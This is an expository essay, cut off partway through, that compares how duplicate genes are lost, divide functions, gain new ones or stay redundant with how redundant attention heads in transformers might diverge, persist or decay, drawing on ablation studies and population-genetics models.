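# Duplicate gene fates as a model for redundant attention heads

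## Duplicate genes, attention heads and the comparison between them

Gene duplication copies a stretch of DNA that contains a gene, leaving the genome with two copies of that gene instead of one. Biologists call the two copies duplicate genes, or paralogs, and regard duplication as the main source of new genes. Most duplicates are later lost. Some survive because the two copies divide the original functions between them or because one gains a new function, and some keep the same function for a very long time.

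Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also contain parts that do the same job as one another. Their attention heads are small units that move information from earlier words to later ones, and engineers can often delete a large share of them with little harm. Other heads have narrow, recognisable jobs, and a few become important only when another head fails. This raises the question of whether heads that share a job later diverge, stay redundant or decay, and whether they do so through processes like those that act on genes. No published paper appears to apply duplicate-gene theory to attention heads in detail. Findings about genes are not direct evidence about heads, so any conclusion carried from one to the other is an inference.

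### How a genome comes to hold two copies

A gene carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Birchler and Yang (2022), in *The multiple fates of gene duplications*, describe several ways a gene can be duplicated. When chromosomes exchange segments, repeated sequences can misalign, leaving one chromosome with two copies of a gene side by side. Mobile stretches of DNA can carry a gene to a new place, though often they carry only a fragment. The whole genome can also double, which copies every gene at once. Nearly all flowering plants have several such duplications in their ancestry, and one occurred in the lineage of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Doubling the whole genome preserves the proportions between gene products, which doubling a single gene upsets.

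A new duplicate starts in a single individual. It becomes part of the species' genome only when it reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it, and most new variants vanish long before that. Chance plays a large part in which duplicates reach fixation. Genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies caused by chance differences in who leaves offspring, can carry a useless duplicate to fixation or eliminate a useful one, and it is strongest in small populations. The review *Gene Duplication* (2004) cites an estimate that one gene in a hundred produces a duplicate that reaches fixation every million years.

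Fixation does not protect a gene from later damage by mutations, which are random changes in DNA. Purifying selection keeps genes working by removing mutations that lower fitness from a population, because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Birchler and Yang give the example of cave fish, which lost their eyes where eyes were of little use. A new duplicate is similarly vulnerable. As long as the other copy works, damage to the duplicate usually does the organism little harm, so selection does little to remove the mutations responsible.

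The most common fate of duplicate genes is loss (nonfunctionalization), in which mutation deletes or disables one copy. In subfunctionalization, each copy loses a different part of the original function, so the organism needs both. The human haemoglobin genes, which work at different stages of development, are the textbook case. In neofunctionalization, one copy gains a new function while the other keeps the original one. Both copies may also keep the original function and stay redundant.

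### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

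A layer contains several attention heads side by side, followed in most models by a block of ordinary artificial neurons. For the token at position i, with vector xᵢ, a head works as follows:

1. It computes a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, where each W is a matrix of learned weights.
2. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the results into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one.
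3. It averages the values with those weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O rᵢ, and adds the product to the residual stream.

Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

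Heads in the same layer only add their outputs to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the others' outputs unchanged. If two heads write similar vectors, they reinforce each other, and removing one leaves the other's contribution in place. Heads in later layers read a stream that contains the earlier heads' output, so removing an early head can change what they do. This is how a backup head becomes active.

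Before training, all the weights are random numbers, drawn separately for each head. Training then adjusts them in many small steps of gradient descent. At each step, the program measures how badly the model predicts the next token (the loss), works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. Most recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. In a simple form, each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight whose gradient is always zero shrinks by half in about 23,000 steps. Researchers also save copies of the model at particular moments in training, called checkpoints, which give an incomplete record of how the model changed, much as fossils do for evolution.

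Researchers ablate a head to find out what it contributes, which means they switch off or replace its output and measure the change. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the two usual methods, setting the output to zero and replacing it with its average over a data set. Using the average disrupts the model less, because a zero can push the rest of the model into states that never occur in normal use. Pruning removes heads permanently to make the network smaller.

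### Where the terms correspond

| | Duplicate genes | Attention heads | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A second gene that descends from the copying of the first | A second head that does the same job | Poor: the heads have no common ancestor |
| Function | What the gene's product does for the organism | What the head reads and adds to the stream | Good: removal experiments measure both |
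| Cost of keeping | Constant mutation, which selection has to offset, plus the expense of making the product | Weight decay, which the gradient has to offset | Partial: decay shrinks all weights smoothly, mutation strikes at random |
| Source of change | Random mutation, then selection and drift in a population | Gradient steps, with noise from the choice of training text | Poor: the gradient points towards lower loss, and there is no population |
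| Loss | Deletion or a disabling mutation | Weights that shrink until the head adds nothing, or pruning | Partial: pruning comes from outside, after the head has formed |

The main difference between duplicate genes and redundant attention heads is how they originate. Duplicate genes start out identical, or nearly so, and any differences between them arise later. Two heads start from separate random weights, so if they end up doing the same job, they got there independently. (The parallel is much closer when engineers deliberately copy parts of a network, as they sometimes do.) Convergence, where unrelated genes come to do similar work, is a better biological match for the ordinary case, but the theory of gene fates is mostly about true duplicates. Biologists can also recognise paralogs by their similar sequences, whatever the genes now do. Heads have no such inherited similarity, so researchers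 have to match them by function.

### Removing one copy, then both

Both fields detect redundancy by removing two components together and comparing the effect with what the separate removals predict. Suppose that a yeast strain without gene A grows at 0.95 of the normal rate, and a strain without gene B at 0.90. If the genes do unrelated work, a strain missing both should grow at about 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If it grows at only 0.50, each gene had been making up for the absence of the other.

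Suppose a language model scores the right next word 3.0 points above a wrong one. Ablating head 1 lowers this margin by 0.1 and ablating head 2 lowers it by 0.2, so ablating both should lower it by 0.3 if the heads are unrelated. If it falls by 1.2 instead, the heads have overlapping functions.

The gene test multiplies effects and the head test adds them, but they differ only in scale, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* (2024) computes the expected effect of a double knockout by summing the logarithms of the single effects. A language model's scores are already logarithmic, since the difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

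Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, ran the test on a large scale. They measured the growth of strains with single and double deletions, and counted a pair as redundant if the strain with both deletions grew worse than the product of the two single-deletion values predicted. Among 90 pairs of unrelated genes, the product predicted growth well, and two pairs fell significantly below it, about as many as expected by chance. Among 201 pairs of duplicates, 69 fell significantly below it, and in 49 of those the yeast survived either deletion but not both. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* (2025) reports the same pattern in cultured cells, where knocking out either of the paralogs CNOT7 and CNOT8 had little or no effect on growth but knocking out both reduced it significantly.

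Dean and colleagues also give a measure of degree. If f_A and f_B are the fitnesses after single deletions and f_AB the fitness after both, then

R = (f_A f_B − f_AB) / (1 − f_AB),

which is 1 for complete redundancy and 0 for none. The invented genes above have R = 0.355/0.50 = 0.71. A counterpart for heads would be the share of the joint damage that the single ablations fail to predict, which in the invented case is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

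For real heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction of two heads as their joint effect minus the two single effects. Its main example is GPT-2-small, an early language model with 144 heads, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for supplying the name, yet ablating all three reduces a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. On the measure just suggested, the redundancy is about 0.47.

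The test takes no account of ancestry. Dean and colleagues point out that two genes with very different biochemistry can pass as redundant if one can partly stand in for the other in its effect on fitness. This blurs the question of whether duplicate genes have kept their old function, but it is also what makes the test usable for heads. Two cautions about the gene test apply to heads as well. First, the yeast grew in one rich medium, and a pair that looks redundant there might not be redundant elsewhere; likewise, a result for heads might not hold on text other than that used to measure it. Second, a double ablation disturbs a network more than a single one, so part of the extra damage could come from the disturbance itself. Gong and colleagues checked for this by removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage but did not bring out the same backups.

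### What would count as divergence, persistence or decay

Sorting heads by outcome requires three measurements: a function score at successive checkpoints, the damage from removing the head alone, and the damage from removing it together with its partner. A function score measures how strongly a head does a particular job. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by behaviour that can be scored this way. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely to be predicted. The researchers also saved dozens of snapshots of each model during training, the kind of record the comparison needs.

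Two heads have diverged only if, at some checkpoint, both scored high on the same job and removing both did more harm than expected from removing each alone. At later checkpoints, their scores must separate and the excess harm must shrink. Duplicate genes meet the first condition automatically because copying makes them alike. Heads may differ from the start, in which case they have not diverged. If removing each head at a later checkpoint harms different kinds of input, all of which both heads once handled, the result resembles subfunctionalization. If one head keeps its old score while the other comes to matter for something new, the result resembles neofunctionalization.

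Visible differences between two genes or two heads are weak evidence that their functions have diverged. Birchler (2024), in *When is it subfunctionalization and when is it not?*, warns that a change in expression (how much of its product each copy makes, and where) does not by itself show that two genes have divided a function. The counterpart of expression in a head is its attention pattern, and Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. A difference in attention patterns should therefore not count as functional divergence until ablation confirms it.

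A redundant pair of heads persists if, up to the last checkpoint, both scores stay high, ablating either head alone has little effect, and ablating both has a large effect. The rate of weight decay gives a rough idea of how long the redundancy must last to count as persistence. If a pair stays redundant for many times the 23,000 steps in the earlier example, weight decay would already have erased one of the heads if nothing had maintained it.

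A falling function score and a single ablation that does not harm performance are both necessary to establish decay, but they are not sufficient. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in an intact model, whether judged by its activity, its local influence on the output or the effect of removing it. Ablating the head and its partner together must therefore do no more harm than ablating the partner alone. Even that result rules out the head as a backup for only one partner, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. An output matrix that has shrunk almost to zero would be firmer evidence, because a head with such a matrix can hardly add anything, whichever other heads are missing.

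### Seoane's duplicated neurons

In the nearest precedent, *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, Seoane (2020) compares duplicated neurons and circuits with duplicated genes and asks what happens to the extra copy. He imagines copying one neuron exactly, adding a few random links between the two, and letting a learning rule strengthen whatever connections lead to success. One neuron might disappear, or the pair might compute more reliably together. They might also split the task between input and output, form a hierarchy in which one controls the other, or find new functions. Seoane calls these conclusions speculative and reports no simulation of them.

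It contains a small cost-benefit model. Each structure consists of parts that fail with probability ε. A working part earns a benefit b, every active part has a running cost, and two active copies of the same part also incur a coordination cost. The best solution is always to keep both structures, one or neither, never one plus a partial backup. When the parts work independently, this is because the net benefit is linear in the active share of each structure, so it is highest when each structure is either fully active or fully inactive.

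The same equations give the condition under which a second copy is worth keeping. It helps only when the first fails and the second works, so its expected benefit is bε(1 − ε), which must exceed the combined burden of running it and coordination. Heads in a finished transformer do not fail at random, so ε is zero and the second copy is never worth keeping. If redundant heads persist through training, something outside this model must account for them. One candidate is random failure during training, since some training recipes use dropout, which switches parts of the network off at random.

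## How duplicate genes are lost, divide a function or gain a new one

In Seoane's model, an extra copy disappears when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A duplicate gene can disappear even if keeping it has no drawbacks, because selection hardly protects it while the other copy works. To explain why both copies of a gene survive, biologists have to show what made damage to either one harmful, and how that happened before one stopped working.

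### Loss by drift

Most animals and plants inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so an individual carries two alleles (versions) of every gene. After a duplication it carries four, two for each copy. If one working allele is enough, a mutation that disables one of the four has no effect on fitness, and drift alone determines whether it spreads to the whole population.

The speed of this process does not depend on how large the population is. Among N individuals, each copy of the gene exists as 2N alleles. If each allele has a probability u of suffering a disabling mutation in a generation, then 2Nu such mutations appear every generation. A neutral mutation that starts as one allele among 2N has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing all the others. Disabling mutations therefore reach fixation at a rate of 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u for each copy, or 2u for the pair, and the chance that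 one copy has stopped working after t generations is

P(loss) ≈ 1 − e^(−2ut).

*Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) uses this formula to state what it calls the classical model. If u is one in a million, the paper's illustrative value, half of all pairs would lose a copy within about 350,000 generations, and 98% within two million. The formula holds when the population size multiplied by u is below about 0.01. In larger populations, individuals with no working allele appear often enough for selection against them to slow the loss.

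In surveys of whole genomes, loss is the usual outcome. A study of zebrafish genes, *Differential transcriptional modulation of duplicated fatty acid-binding protein genes*, cites Lynch and Conery (2000) for evidence that most duplicates disappear. Ward and Durrett (2004), in *Subfunctionalization*, cite the same survey for signs that selection is weak for a period just after duplication. Mutations that change the protein are more common, relative to silent mutations, in young duplicates than in old ones, as expected if selection at first removes few of them.

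The formula underestimates, though, how many duplicate pairs survive after a whole genome doubles. Force and colleagues collected the survival figures. In several groups of fish, between 30% and 75% of the duplicated genes still have two working copies after 50 to 100 million years. In the frog *Xenopus laevis* the share is about half after 30 million years, and in maize it is 72% after 11 million. Maize is an annual plant, so 11 million years is about 11 million generations. With u at one in a million, the formula predicts that fewer than one pair in a billion would survive that long. Even with u ten times lower, it predicts only 11%.

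In the frog, purifying selection acts on both copies of the surviving pairs, and the fish populations contain few disabled alleles, so the survivors don't look like pairs that just haven't lost a copy yet. Some pairs could survive because losing a copy would upset the proportions of gene products. Force and colleagues doubt that this explains these cases, because most of these genes have lost a copy in some related species.

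### Ohno's argument for new functions

The geneticist Susumu Ohno set out the best-known explanation of how duplicate genes gain new functions in his book *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970). An essential gene can change little, since most mutations that might lead to a new function would damage the old one first. If the gene is duplicated, one copy can do the original work while the other accumulates mutations that would have been fatal in a single gene. A few of these may produce something useful, and selection then spreads and preserves the altered copy.

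Ohno is best known for the idea that one copy can gain a new function, but *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates* points out that he also described two other outcomes, in which the copies could divide the old functions or both keep all of them. The paper also argues that biologists often confuse outcomes with the mechanisms that produce them. The distinction matters because two quite different mechanisms can divide a function between two genes.

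The weakness of Ohno's argument is that the spare copy is always exposed to disabling mutations. Wagner (1998) argues that harmful mutations are much more frequent than advantageous ones, so the copy is more likely to decay than improve. If useful mutations reach fixation at rate b and disabling ones at rate u, the chance that a useful one is fixed first is b/(b + u). If b is a thousandth of u, about one pair in a thousand would gain a new function and the rest would lose a copy.

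Selection makes a duplicate gene somewhat more likely to gain a new function than the raw mutation rates suggest, because it helps useful mutations spread, while disabling ones spread only by drift. A large population also improves the odds, because it produces more useful mutations without changing the rate at which neutral ones become fixed. But Ward and Durrett cite theoretical work by Walsh (1995) in which gaining a new function rarely preserves a pair unless useful mutations are fairly common compared with harmful ones and bring a large advantage.

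Gaining a new function does not always preserve both copies. Force and colleagues note that the unaltered copy becomes indispensable only if the altered one has lost some essential part of the old function. If the altered copy can perform both functions, the unaltered copy is still a spare, and mutation can disable it.

There are convincing cases of duplicate genes gaining new functions. Birchler and Yang give the bithorax complex of the fruit fly, a row of genes that apparently arose by repeated duplication and now give each body segment its identity. They also mention a family of 256 genes in the small plant *Arabidopsis* for cytochrome P450 enzymes, which make hormones, defensive compounds and much else. Deciding what counts as a new function is harder. Birchler and Yang suggest a test from the geneticist Hermann Muller, who defined a mutation as producing something new if adding another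 normal copy of the gene doesn't change the mutation's effect. They concede that the test becomes unreliable for genes whose effects depend on how many copies there are.

The simple race also assumes that useful and degenerative mutations are distinct, and that the two copies function independently. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* describes a degenerative mutation that itself produced a new function in cephalochordates, which are small, fish-like relatives of the vertebrates. It also notes that the main models of duplicate genes all treat the products of the two copies as independent. That assumption would be risky for attention heads, which all write to the same residual stream.

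### New functions that are older than the duplication

A spare copy is much less likely to be disabled before it becomes useful if the second function already exists when the gene duplicates. In the model called escape from adaptive conflict, a single gene does two jobs, and mutations that improve one tend to make the other worse, so the gene does neither as well as it could. After duplication, each copy can specialize in one job, and selection favours the improvements as they arise.

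The standard example of duplicate genes dividing a function comes from how yeast uses the sugar galactose. *Gene duplication and the evolution of moonlighting proteins* (Espinosa-Cantú, Ascencio and colleagues, 2015) describes an ancestral protein that both processed galactose and helped to switch other genes on. After duplication, the protein Gal1 kept processing galactose and Gal3 took over the regulation. The division is not quite complete, since Gal1 can still act as a regulator under some conditions, including when GAL3, the gene for Gal3, is missing. The division is cleaner in chickens, where one ancestral protein served both as an enzyme and as a structural component of the lens of the eye. Today one copy is abundant in the lens and has no enzyme activity, while the other works as an enzyme, mainly in the heart and brain.

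A second model, innovation-amplification-divergence, starts with a weak side activity of an existing protein. If a change in the environment makes that activity useful, selection favours individuals with extra copies of the gene because they make more of the protein. The extra copies also provide more places where an improving mutation can occur. Once one copy performs the new function well, the surplus copies no longer help and can disappear. Selection therefore maintains the extra copies from the beginning, unlike in Ohno's scenario, where it does not protect the spare copy until that copy acquires a new function.

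These accounts imply different traces in DNA. *An Overview of Duplicated Gene Detection Methods* explains that if both functions existed before the duplication and each copy then specialized, both copies should show signs of positive selection, meaning selection in favour of new mutations. Under Ohno's account, mainly the copy with the new function should show these signs. A third possibility is that neither copy shows them, because neither has improved.

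### How damage can preserve both copies

Force and colleagues proposed that harmful mutations, which usually eliminate duplicate genes, can instead make both copies indispensable. They called this model duplication-degeneration-complementation. The model's premise is that a gene often works in several places or at several stages of life, and that separate stretches of DNA control its activity in each. These regulatory elements lie outside the coding region, the part that specifies the protein. In the fruit fly gene *cut*, a region of 120,000 DNA letters controls activity in different tissues, and mutations in it fall into five classes with different effects. A mutation can therefore remove one part of a gene's function, which Force and colleagues call a subfunction, and leave the others intact.

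A fish gene might have two such elements, one for fins and one for nerves, both essential. After duplication, a mutation disables the fin element of copy A. The fish is unaffected because copy B still works in the fins. Another mutation then disables the nerve element of copy B, again without effect, because copy A still works in the nerves. The fish now needs both copies, though neither has improved or gained a function. Purifying selection therefore preserves both, whereas before the two mutations it would not have prevented the loss of one.

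Simple counting gives the probability of this outcome if each element acquires disabling mutations at rate r, each coding region acquires them at rate c, and no mutation is useful.

1. The two copies have four elements and two coding regions between them, so mutations arrive at a total rate of 4r + 2c. The first one must hit an element, since damage to a coding region eliminates that copy at once. The chance of this is 4r/(4r + 2c), or 2r/(2r + c).
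2. Suppose that it disabled the fin element of copy A. Copy B must now keep its fin element and its coding region, and selection removes any mutation in them.
3. Three harmless targets remain: the nerve element of copy A (rate r), the coding region of copy A (rate c) and the nerve element of copy B (rate r). A hit on either of the first two leaves copy A useless. A hit on the third divides the function. Its chance of coming first is r/(2r + c).

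Multiplying the two chances gives

P(subfunctionalization) = 2r²/(2r + c)².

Putting two elements into the general equation in Force and colleagues' paper gives the same result. If r and c are equal, the probability is 2/9. It can never exceed one half, even if coding regions never mutate, because the second hit would then be as likely to fall on the damaged copy as on the intact one.

However, r and c may not be close to equal. Durrett and Popovic (2009), in *Degenerate Diffusions Arising from Gene Duplication Models*, observe that a regulatory site may be only about ten DNA letters long and a gene several hundred. If c is 30 times r, the probability falls to 1/512. Force and colleagues answered this kind of objection in their original paper by saying that many genes have large regulatory regions and more than two elements.

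Additional elements help preserve the pair because they give mutations more places to land without eliminating a copy. Suppose that the first mutation damaged an element of copy A and that k elements are still intact in both copies. The next harmless mutation damages another element of A with probability kr/(c + 2kr), which reduces k by one and lets the process continue. With the same probability it damages an element of B, which preserves the pair. Otherwise it hits A's coding region, and A is lost. Adding the probabilities of all the routes that preserve the pair gives the following values.

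| Rate per element, r, relative to c | Chance with two elements | Chance with five elements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 1/30 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The model could explain a good part of the surviving pairs in fish and frogs if genes have five elements and r is at least about a third of c, but almost none if genes have two elements and small regulatory sites. The result therefore depends heavily on how complex the typical gene is, and on the assumption that each mutation either destroys an element or leaves it alone. Lynch and Force (2000), in *The Probability of Duplicate Gene Preservation by Subfunctionalization*, found that preservation becomes much more likely if even a moderate share of mutations only weaken an element.

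The outcome is usually settled quickly by evolutionary standards. For genes with two elements, Ward and Durrett give the mean time until either subfunctionalization or loss as (6r + c)/(2(2r + c)²), which is about 3.9 million years if r and c are both one in ten million per year. In genes with more elements, the pair becomes safe from loss while some elements still work in both genes. Force and colleagues calculate that with more than five elements, over half still do at that point. Mutation then removes the surplus copies at random from one gene or the other. With r at one in ten million per year, half of the remaining surplus would be lost within about 3.5 million years. Subfunctionalized genes can therefore overlap considerably for a long time.

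Force and colleagues illustrate the model with two zebrafish genes, *eng1* and *eng1b*. *eng1* is active in the buds that become the front fins, and *eng1b* is active in certain nerve cells of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Mice and chickens have a single counterpart, which is active both in those nerve cells and in the buds that become forelimbs or wings. The simplest explanation is that the ancestral gene was active in both places and each zebrafish copy lost activity in one of them. Force and colleagues confirmed that the pair came from the duplication of a large piece of chromosome by checking which genes lie nearby. They still considered the question open, because a definitive test would have to identify the regulatory elements themselves, in zebrafish and in related species with and without the duplication.

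For two attention heads to divide a function as duplicate genes can, each head would have to do at least two jobs that training could weaken separately.

### Why the chance falls in large populations

The counting argument follows a single line of descent, in which each mutation replaces what was there before. In a population, individuals with a divided pair compete with individuals that carry one intact gene and one dead copy. Both are equally healthy, so it is not obvious why population size should matter.

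Offspring inherit a fatal mutation more often from carriers of a divided pair than from carriers of a single intact gene. A divided pair depends on two coding regions and two elements, so fatal mutations occur at a rate of 2c + 2r. A single intact gene depends on one coding region and two elements, so the rate is c + 2r. The divided pair therefore loses an extra fraction c of its offspring in every generation. The same difference appears in the equations that Ward and Durrett derive for copies lying side by side on a chromosome.

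With c at one in 100,000, that disadvantage is tiny. In a population of a few thousand, drift overwhelms it, and the simple formula is accurate. In a population of millions, chance fluctuations are proportionally much smaller, so the disadvantage is enough to keep the divided pair from taking over. Durrett and Popovic report that in simulations by Lynch and Force using this value of c, the probability of subfunctionalization matched the formula up to a population of about 10,000 and then dropped rapidly towards zero.

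In their own simulations, Ward and Durrett found that the decline is exponential. For copies on different chromosomes, it was roughly proportional to e^(−0.0005N). They had raised the mutation rate tenfold to save computing time, so a simulated population of 1,000 corresponds roughly to humans and one of 100,000 to fruit flies. At that rate, the human figure would be about 60% of the small-population value, and the fruit fly figure would be effectively zero. Durrett and Popovic later proved the exponential decline mathematically for a simplified version with two elements and one set of chromosomes per individual.

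Durrett and Popovic's proof assumes that the population stays the same size, that no mutations are beneficial and that everyone already carries the duplicate. Real populations can break these assumptions. Fruit fly numbers rise and fall with the seasons, and a doubled genome begins with a single individual, so a function may divide while the population is still small. Even a low success rate could produce many divided pairs if there are enough duplications. Durrett and Popovic conclude that subfunctionalization can still occur in a species with a large population, but only with help from either positive selection or some episode in the population's history.

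Lynch and Force were more optimistic, putting the limit at a long-term effective population size of around 100,000, especially for genes with more than two subfunctions. Effective size measures how strongly drift acts and is usually much smaller than the number of individuals. Since large populations also make it easier to gain a new function, the theory predicts that division by damage is most common in small populations and new functions in large ones. A neural network in training has no population, so nothing in it corresponds to this effect.

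### Divided function as a step towards a new one

In *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization*, Rastogi and Liberles (2005) used simulated proteins to test whether dividing a function can lead to gaining a new one. Each protein was a chain of 64 amino acids folded into a small cube, and it could bind two target molecules at neighbouring sites. The cell also contained a third target that the protein could not bind at first. They duplicated the gene in a population of 1,000 cells and let it mutate for 200 generations. Cells that could no longer bind the first two targets died, and cells that came to bind the third were 5% more likely to reproduce.

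Rastogi and Liberles ran two versions, each with ten different proteins and ten repetitions. In one, the two copies could divide the function, with each binding one of the original targets. In the other, at least one copy had to bind both targets, so they could not divide the function. These were the average numbers of cells at the end.

| Result after 200 generations, per 1,000 cells | Division possible | Division impossible |
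|---|---|---|
| Third target bound, old functions not divided | 510 | 552 |
| Third target bound, old functions also divided | 84 | – |
| Old functions divided, third target not bound | 13 | – |
| One copy lost, third target not bound | 275 | 370 |
| Both copies still redundant | 71 | 30 |

When division was possible, fewer cells simply lost a copy and slightly more gained the new ability (594, compared with 552 when division was not possible). Of the 97 cells with a divided function, 84 had also come to bind the third target. This is because once copy A no longer has to bind one of the old targets, the site it used for this can change freely while selection still protects the rest of the gene. A divided pair therefore has no time limit for gaining a new function, unlike the spare copy in Ohno's scenario, which can be lost before it gains one.

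The experiment supports the mechanism, but its absolute numbers mean little. Each gene acquired on average one mutation per generation, and a tenth of the genes were switched off in every generation, both far higher rates than in nature. The new ability was also easy to acquire, since more than half the cells did so even when the copies had not divided the old function. The results suggest that a pair observed today with a new function may have survived early on because the copies divided the old one, even if later changes have obscured that division.

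### When a change in expression does not show a divided function

In living organisms, the usual evidence for subfunctionalization is that the two copies of a gene are expressed differently. *Identification and Expression of the Family of Classical Protein-Tyrosine Phosphatases in Zebrafish*, a survey of one enzyme family, is a typical example. Mammals have 37 genes in this family, and zebrafish have two copies of 14 of them. In half of these pairs, the copies are active in complementary places, which fits the duplication-degeneration-complementation model, according to the survey. In the other half, the expression patterns look similar.

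Birchler lists several other explanations for differences of this kind. First, they may not matter. Alleles of single-copy genes also vary in where and how strongly they are active, often without affecting the organism, and a gene may be critical in one cell type and irrelevant elsewhere. Expression can also drift between the copies, with one growing stronger as the other weakens, while the total stays the same. The copies then split the amount of product between them without dividing the function.

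The third explanation, hypofunctionalization, is the most misleading because deletion experiments can make it look as if each copy has its own job. Suppose a cell needs 60 units of a protein and the original gene made 100. After duplication, mutations weaken both copies until each makes 35. Their total of 70 is enough, but deleting either copy leaves only 35 and harms the organism. Both copies are therefore necessary even though they do the same job. If a mutation later raises one copy's output to 60 or more, the other becomes disposable again.

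Birchler reserves the term subfunctionalization for cases where the pair cannot return to a single gene in this way. He considers the conclusion justified when the copies are active in different cell types, without overlap, and deleting either one does harm. Survival for a very long time also suggests subfunctionalization but does not prove it, since a pair can persist for other reasons. Identical expression patterns do not rule out divergence, because an enzyme can begin to act on a different substance without any change in expression.

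Part of the disagreement is over what "function" means. *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* points out that some biologists use the word for the protein's chemical activity, while Force and colleagues mainly meant the places where the gene is active. A pair of duplicates can be fully divided in one sense and completely redundant in the other.

Hypofunctionalization matters for interpreting ablation experiments. If removing either of two attention heads worsens performance, the heads may have different jobs, or both may contribute weakly to the same job.

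### A survey of 926,814 duplications

*Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling* (2025) is the largest attempt to see which fates are common, covering 143 species from across the tree of life. The researchers tested whether the copy whose sequence changes more slowly tends to keep the original function, an idea that follows from Ohno's argument. For each gene family, they estimated how much sequence change to expect on each branch of the family tree, then looked for copies that had changed significantly more or less than expected.

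In 86% of the duplications, both copies had evolved at similar rates, while in the other 14% one copy had changed significantly faster. The 14% may understate how common Ohno's scenario is, because about 70% of the duplications were recent, found on the outermost branches of the trees, and unequal rates were more common among older pairs, which have had more time to diverge. Equal rates also do not prove that the functions have stayed the same, since two copies that each lose half of an old function could change at the same speed.

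To find out which copy had kept the old function, the researchers compared each one with the corresponding gene in a species that lacks the duplication, using that gene as a stand-in for the ancestor. They first compared protein structures. Faster-changing sequences would be expected to have less similar structures anyway, so they chose comparison genes at roughly matching distances. Where the copies had evolved at unequal rates, the slower one had a median structural similarity of 0.766 to its comparison gene, and the faster one 0.723. Where the rates were equal, the medians were nearly the same, at 0.856 and 0.851.

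The second comparison used gene expression in 16 animal and 20 plant species. Compared with the slower copy, the faster copy had a pattern of activity across tissues that was less like the comparison gene's, and it tended to be active in fewer tissues. Pairs with unequal rates had less similar expression than pairs with equal rates in 13 of the 16 animals and 19 of the 20 plants.

These results fit Ohno's model, in which one copy is conserved while the other diverges, but they do not show that the faster-evolving copy has gained a new function. We would also expect a copy to become active in fewer tissues if it had lost regulatory elements, as in the model of Force and colleagues, or if it was on its way to being lost altogether. In *Arabidopsis*, the faster-evolving copy of the gene PRP18 showed no detectable activity in young seedlings, and plants with a disrupted version looked normal.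 The survey also provides little information about how often copies are lost, because it excluded duplications in which one copy soon disappeared.

The gene RNF113 shows how difficult it is to infer the fate of duplicates from their expression and rates of evolution. It duplicated separately in the human and mouse lineages. The fruit fly has a single copy, which is active in many tissues and necessary for both the nervous system and sperm production. In humans, the slower-evolving copy is still widely active and keeps the role in the nervous system, while the faster-evolving copy is active only in the testis, where it is necessary for sperm production. In mice, the two copies evolved at similar rates and are both still widely active, yet one is needed for the nervous system and the other for sperm production. If the ancestral gene had the same functions as the fruit fly gene, both species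 have divided those functions between their copies in the same way, even though one human copy looks as if it gained a new function, as Ohno proposed, and the mouse copies look redundant.

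## Why some duplicate genes remain redundant

Unlike the mouse copies of RNF113, some duplicate genes keep doing the same work. Kafri, Springer and Pilpel (2009) note in *Genetic Redundancy* that many crucial parts of signalling, development and metabolism have redundant copies, and that this redundancy is surprisingly stable over long periods. The stability is puzzling because selection cannot preserve a gene whose loss does not reduce fitness.

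Birchler and Yang argue that selection can favor a spare copy as insurance only if one copy regularly fails to do its job without being deleted. Otherwise, individuals with a spare leave no more offspring than individuals without one. Any explanation therefore has to identify either a harm from losing a copy or a reason why the loss cannot happen on its own.

### More product, or the right proportions

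The simplest explanation is that the organism needs more of the product than one gene can make. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, say that this case poses no real theoretical difficulty, since selection both spreads and preserves the extra copies. Their examples include the many genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the machinery that builds proteins. If this explanation is correct, deleting either copy should do harm, so a single deletion would not show the copies to be redundant even though they do the same job.

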